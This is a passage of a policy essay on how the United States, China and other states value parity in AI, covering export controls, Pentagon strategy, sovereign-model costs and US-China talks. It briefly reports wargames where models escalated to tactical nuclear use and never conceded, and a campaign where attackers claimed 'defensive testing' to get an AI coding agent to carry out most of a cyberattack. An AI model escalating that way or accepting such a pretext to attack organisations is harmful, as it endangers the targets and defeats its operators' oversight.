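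The games are even weaker evidence about governments. A model has no family in a target city and no voters or generals to persuade. Tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95 per cent of the games, whereas no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, though Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis. The study is more useful to a defence ministry considering asking a model for advice in a crisis, because it shows that a model that seems cautious in one test may act very differently under a deadline.

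## How the United States, China and other states judge what parity is worth

Few governments say how much AI would be enough for them. Official strategies promise leadership, but governments can make such promises without acting on them. Budgets, purchases and export rules are better evidence of what a government thinks a lead is worth.

### American strategy: a lead in principle, access in practice

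The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 treats "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance as a national security need. In November 2026, Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also reports his reason, which was that any AI-based attack comes from foreign models, mostly Chinese ones, and that the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier.

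One of the best-documented attacks is a counterexample to his claim. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The group told the model that it was doing defensive testing, and the model then did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A lead in models therefore protects the leader only if the leader also controls who uses them.

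Pete Hegseth also wrote of dominance in his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, but most of his orders in it concern access and adoption. Companies that sell models to the Pentagon must be able to supply their latest version within 30 days of its public release. Hegseth launched seven projects, including AI agents for battle management, better simulations, and GenAI.mil, a service meant to give the department's three million staff access to frontier models. A new board can waive the department's own rules when they delay the work.

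The 30-day rule does not give American forces exclusive use of a model, because they may receive it up to a month after the public does. The rule suits a department that is more worried about its own slowness than about having exclusive access.

The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and AI in the 2026 fiscal year, much of it for drones. Its 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, or together at most 6 per cent of that one-year request. The comparison shows how much of the cost of an AI-equipped force is equipment. Private investors had already paid to build the frontier models, so the smaller sum doesn't mean that the Pentagon thinks little of them.

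The Pentagon's general strategy towards China is more modest than its AI strategy. In its December 2025 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon said it did not seek to dominate China, only to stop any country from dominating the United States or its allies in the Indo-Pacific. That is a balance-of-power policy, and parity in AI might be enough for it. The two strategies are consistent if Washington needs a lead in AI to make up for disadvantages such as having to fight far from home, but the report doesn't include that argument.

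### How large a lead the export controls seek

Export controls give a clearer idea of how large a lead Washington wants. For a long time it sought only to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that this was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In October the administration imposed broad controls on selling AI chips to China.

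In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the rule covered the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also sorted countries into three groups: eighteen close allies got preferential access to American technology, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and the rest faced a cap on imported computing power. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

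In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation older than the Blackwell chips American labs were buying, in return for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump suggested Blackwell sales might follow in two or three years, once those chips were no longer the best.

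This largely restores the older policy. If China may only buy chips that are a few years old, the chips it can buy improve as America's do, and the United States keeps a lead, though not the largest possible one. The US government earns revenue, and Chinese developers have a reason to keep using American hardware. But a Chinese company can partly make up for older chips by buying more of them.

Washington has become stricter about rented computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

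| American measure | Effect | What it seeks |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule for new models | Forces get public models quickly | Access |
| Voluntary early viewing for federal agencies | Agencies see some models up to 30 days early | A lead of weeks |
| Licensed H200 sales | China gets older chips | A limited lead |
| Licences for chips sent to five countries | Chinese companies can rent less computing power | A larger lead |
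| June 2026 order on Anthropic's models | Foreign users lose access | Denial |

### What China's plans aim for

China's State Council treated parity in AI as only a stage on the way to leadership. The main goals it set in July 2017 were for China to be level with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. American intelligence agencies concluded in their March 2025 threat assessment that China almost certainly had a strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

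Later Chinese plans give more weight to adoption. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 has headline targets of more than 70 per cent penetration for intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The State Council set no comparable target for how Chinese models should rank against foreign ones.

China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligentised" warfare as on the horizon. At the Communist Party's congress in 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of uncrewed, intelligent combat forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. A good model used in every headquarters may serve that purpose better than the world's best model used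 in only one.

### Is Beijing racing for the best model?

Analysts disagree about whether Beijing wants the most advanced model or mainly wants AI in wide use. Those who see a race for the most advanced model can cite an April 2023 Politburo meeting that called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. But translators render this phrase both as "artificial general intelligence" and as "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious goal.

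China's companies are less ambiguous about their goals. DeepSeek says it is trying to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive presented a plan for reaching superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The state is helping to provide the hardware. In 2024 it set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, nearly six times the size of the AI industry fund it created the following year.

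People who think Beijing mainly wants wide use of AI can cite the AI Plus targets and Xi's call in April 2025 for AI development strongly oriented towards applications. They can also cite Chinese companies' publication of many of their best models, which a state hoping for a secret, decisive lead would be unlikely to encourage. But a follower loses little by publishing models that trail the leader's, so publication would be stronger evidence if a Chinese company took the lead and Beijing still allowed it.

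Chinese companies have also ordered few H200 chips. Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times, attributes this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. If he is right, Beijing is accepting slower progress now to become self-reliant later, which suggests it doesn't expect the race to end in a year or two. But the companies may not have needed the H200 while they could rent better chips abroad. If the November rules work, H200 orders should rise unless Beijing is holding them back.

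The evidence fits a division of labour in which the Chinese state promotes use and pays for chips while companies pursue the frontier. American chip controls would hurt both efforts, because serving 1.4 billion people also takes enormous computing power. But the disagreement over China's priorities matters for the claim that China would race ahead if America slowed down, because a government content with good models in wide use has less reason to do so.

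### Horowitz and Kahn on the cost of chasing AGI

In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, September 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the United States is losing the contest to put AI to use because it is fixated on AGI. They argue that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and that a government that bets on it may neglect to use the AI that already exists. China could then gain more from AI than the United States does, even if American companies always had slightly better models.

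The argument holds only if the two goals compete for resources, and money is not the main resource at stake. Private investors pay for most frontier training in the United States, so if a company trained a smaller model, the money saved would not go to teaching army clerks to use AI. The goals do compete for computing power, electricity, skilled engineers and senior officials' attention. For example, a president who believes that one breakthrough will decide the outcome has little reason to spend time on purchasing rules.

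In the year after the article appeared, the best models became able to complete long cyberattacks that cheaper ones could not, so access to the frontier now matters more for a cyber unit than Horowitz and Kahn's argument might suggest. But Hegseth's January memorandum contains so many measures to speed up adoption that the Pentagon seems to have accepted much of their diagnosis. Their argument can hold even if the frontier is valuable, as long as more effort on adoption would achieve more than the same effort on models, which is probably true of a logistics command.

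### States that depend on foreign models

The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and they produced all of the 50 top-ranked models. Woodward and Rogoyski, who take these figures from CNAS, argue that other states use frontier models only with a producer's permission.

In June 2026 those states learned how quickly they could lose that permission. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality in time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, including those that had bought it through a large cloud platform. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners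 from the licence requirement for the more specialised model, and on 1 July foreign users regained access to the other model, with tighter safeguards.

A company cannot promise to disobey its own government, so a better contract would not have helped these customers. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

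Galileo was an easier problem, however, because a navigation system as good as GPS stays useful for many years, whereas an AI model that matches the frontier can fall behind in months.

### The price of a national model

Woodward and Rogoyski cite two trends that allow a rough estimate of how far behind a state with a smaller budget would be. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Every eight months, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance, a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

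A year-old frontier model therefore cost about 3.5 times less to train than today's, and training its equivalent now would take 2.8 times less computing power than the original did. Matching it now would cost about a tenth as much as training today's frontier model (3.5 × 2.8 = 9.8), so a state falls about one year behind the frontier for each tenfold shortfall in its training budget.

| Training budget compared with the leader's | Lag now | Lag in three years if the budget stays flat |
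|---|---|---|
| One third | 6 months | 2.1 years |
| One tenth | 1 year | 2.6 years |
| One hundredth | 2 years | 3.6 years |

With a flat budget, the lag grows by more than six months every year. To hold it steady, the state would have to multiply its spending by 3.5 each year, as the leader does. The estimate also understates how hard it is to follow, because it leaves out failed runs, data and staff, and assumes that the state can get the chips and knows the latest methods. The leaders' costs may grow more slowly as power and capital become harder to find, which would help followers.

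Official programmes are small by this standard. The IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, has a budget of about 10,400 crore rupees ($1.2 billion) for everything from chips to training courses. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that a single frontier model will cost $1–3 billion in late 2027. Britain has promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, less than a quarter of the $3–5 billion that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs. The European Union wants to mobilise €200 billion, partly for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together, these gigafactories would have fewer chips than the 550,000 in Colossus 2, a single data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

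### Four ways to live without the frontier

These governments know that they can't match American spending, and most of them aren't seeking a lead. India's Economic Survey of January 2026 favoured smaller models for particular uses over competition at frontier scale. Britain's AI plan of January 2025 called for the country to make AI as well as use it, but in areas where it could build national champions. The options for these governments fall into four groups, which a state can combine.

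| Option | Example | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own models | French armed forces' agreement with Mistral, a Paris company | Nobody abroad can switch them off | They trail the frontier, and the chips are foreign |
| Guaranteed access | The United Arab Emirates' partnership with the United States | Use of leading hardware and models | The supplier sets political terms |
| Alliance | The EU's shared gigafactories | A larger budget than any member's | Members must agree on who uses them |
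| Specialisation | Britain's AI Security Institute | Expertise that producers want | It may not protect access in a crisis |

The Emirates have gone furthest in trading independence for access. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the country has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Many other national programmes are similarly dependent but have not struck such a deal. About 70 per cent of the projects CNAS tracked have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

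Specialisation could give a state some bargaining power. Even the United States and China depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chipmaking, including Taiwanese factories and Dutch makers of lithography machines. If the Netherlands lost access to AI, it could in principle restrict exports of these machines in response, though that would be a drastic step against an ally. Britain's expertise in testing models is useful to American companies and officials, but withdrawing it would be a much weaker threat.

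Woodward and Rogoyski think that most states should settle for controlling the computers on which models run. A government can run open-weight or licensed models on its own machines for sensitive work, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of cyber defence, such as sorting alerts and deciding which flaws to repair first, doesn't need the best model. They call this capability "a floor, not parity", because attackers may still have something better.

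The longer a cut-off lasts, the more this fallback is worth. Suppose a ministry would lose $5 million a day without any model and $2 million a day with a weaker one. The fallback would save $57 million in a 19-day interruption like that of June 2026. At $15 million a year, it would pay for itself only if the yearly chance of such an interruption were above 26 per cent. In a 90-day crisis it would save $270 million, and a chance of 6 per cent would be enough.

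A second American supplier would help if the first went bankrupt, but one order from Washington could stop both. Chinese open-weight models avoid that problem, and nobody can remotely disable a copy that a state already holds. But Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future models. Washington might also restrict Chinese open-weight models, and reports in July 2026 that it was considering doing so alarmed many American technology companies. A state that keeps its own copies is safe from both governments as long as those copies remain good enough.

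### Would the United States or China settle for parity?

Most states can't reach parity with the leaders, so they aim for sufficiency. Only the United States and China could choose parity with each other. Parity would improve China's position, so Chinese support for a more equal relationship doesn't show that China would stop at parity. The United States is ahead, so its willingness to give up some of its lead would be better evidence of how much a state values parity.

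Trump has said he will give up very little. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he puts the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", about twice most outside estimates, and says that a leader doesn't open its technology to its rival. Trump sees the lead as something to keep, whereas Amodei saw a lead as time that America could use for safety.

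Trump nevertheless agreed to talk. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Chinese and American officials had discussed AI shortly before the visit, in exchanges that the state news agency Xinhua called candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls these talks their first AI dialogue, although the two countries' officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. At the end of the visit, the governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further dialogue by November. They also adopted, or at least tolerated, Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying only that it respects the American wording.

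Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

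Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that Xi appealed more generally for AI to always remain under human control. Trump told NBC that they favoured at least minimal guardrails. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. It is unclear how far officials got with the exchange on testing.

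The understanding about military decisions would constrain neither side much. An army could comply by having an officer approve a list of targets that an AI system had chosen, even if the officer had no time to check it. Liao warns that commanders under pressure may come to rely on the AI system's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

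A state that considered parity enough would accept limits on its own lead and let the other side check them. Neither the United States nor China has done so. The closest American step has been to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but Washington chose a chip that would leave the United States ahead.

China once treated a small nuclear force as sufficient, keeping no more than a few hundred warheads for decades while the superpowers had tens of thousands. The Pentagon's December 2025 report put the Chinese stockpile in the low 600s in 2024 and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Chinese strategists have long worried that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons could defeat a small force. If that is why China is building more warheads, a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is unlikely to change its plans, because such a promise would not protect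 Chinese missiles.
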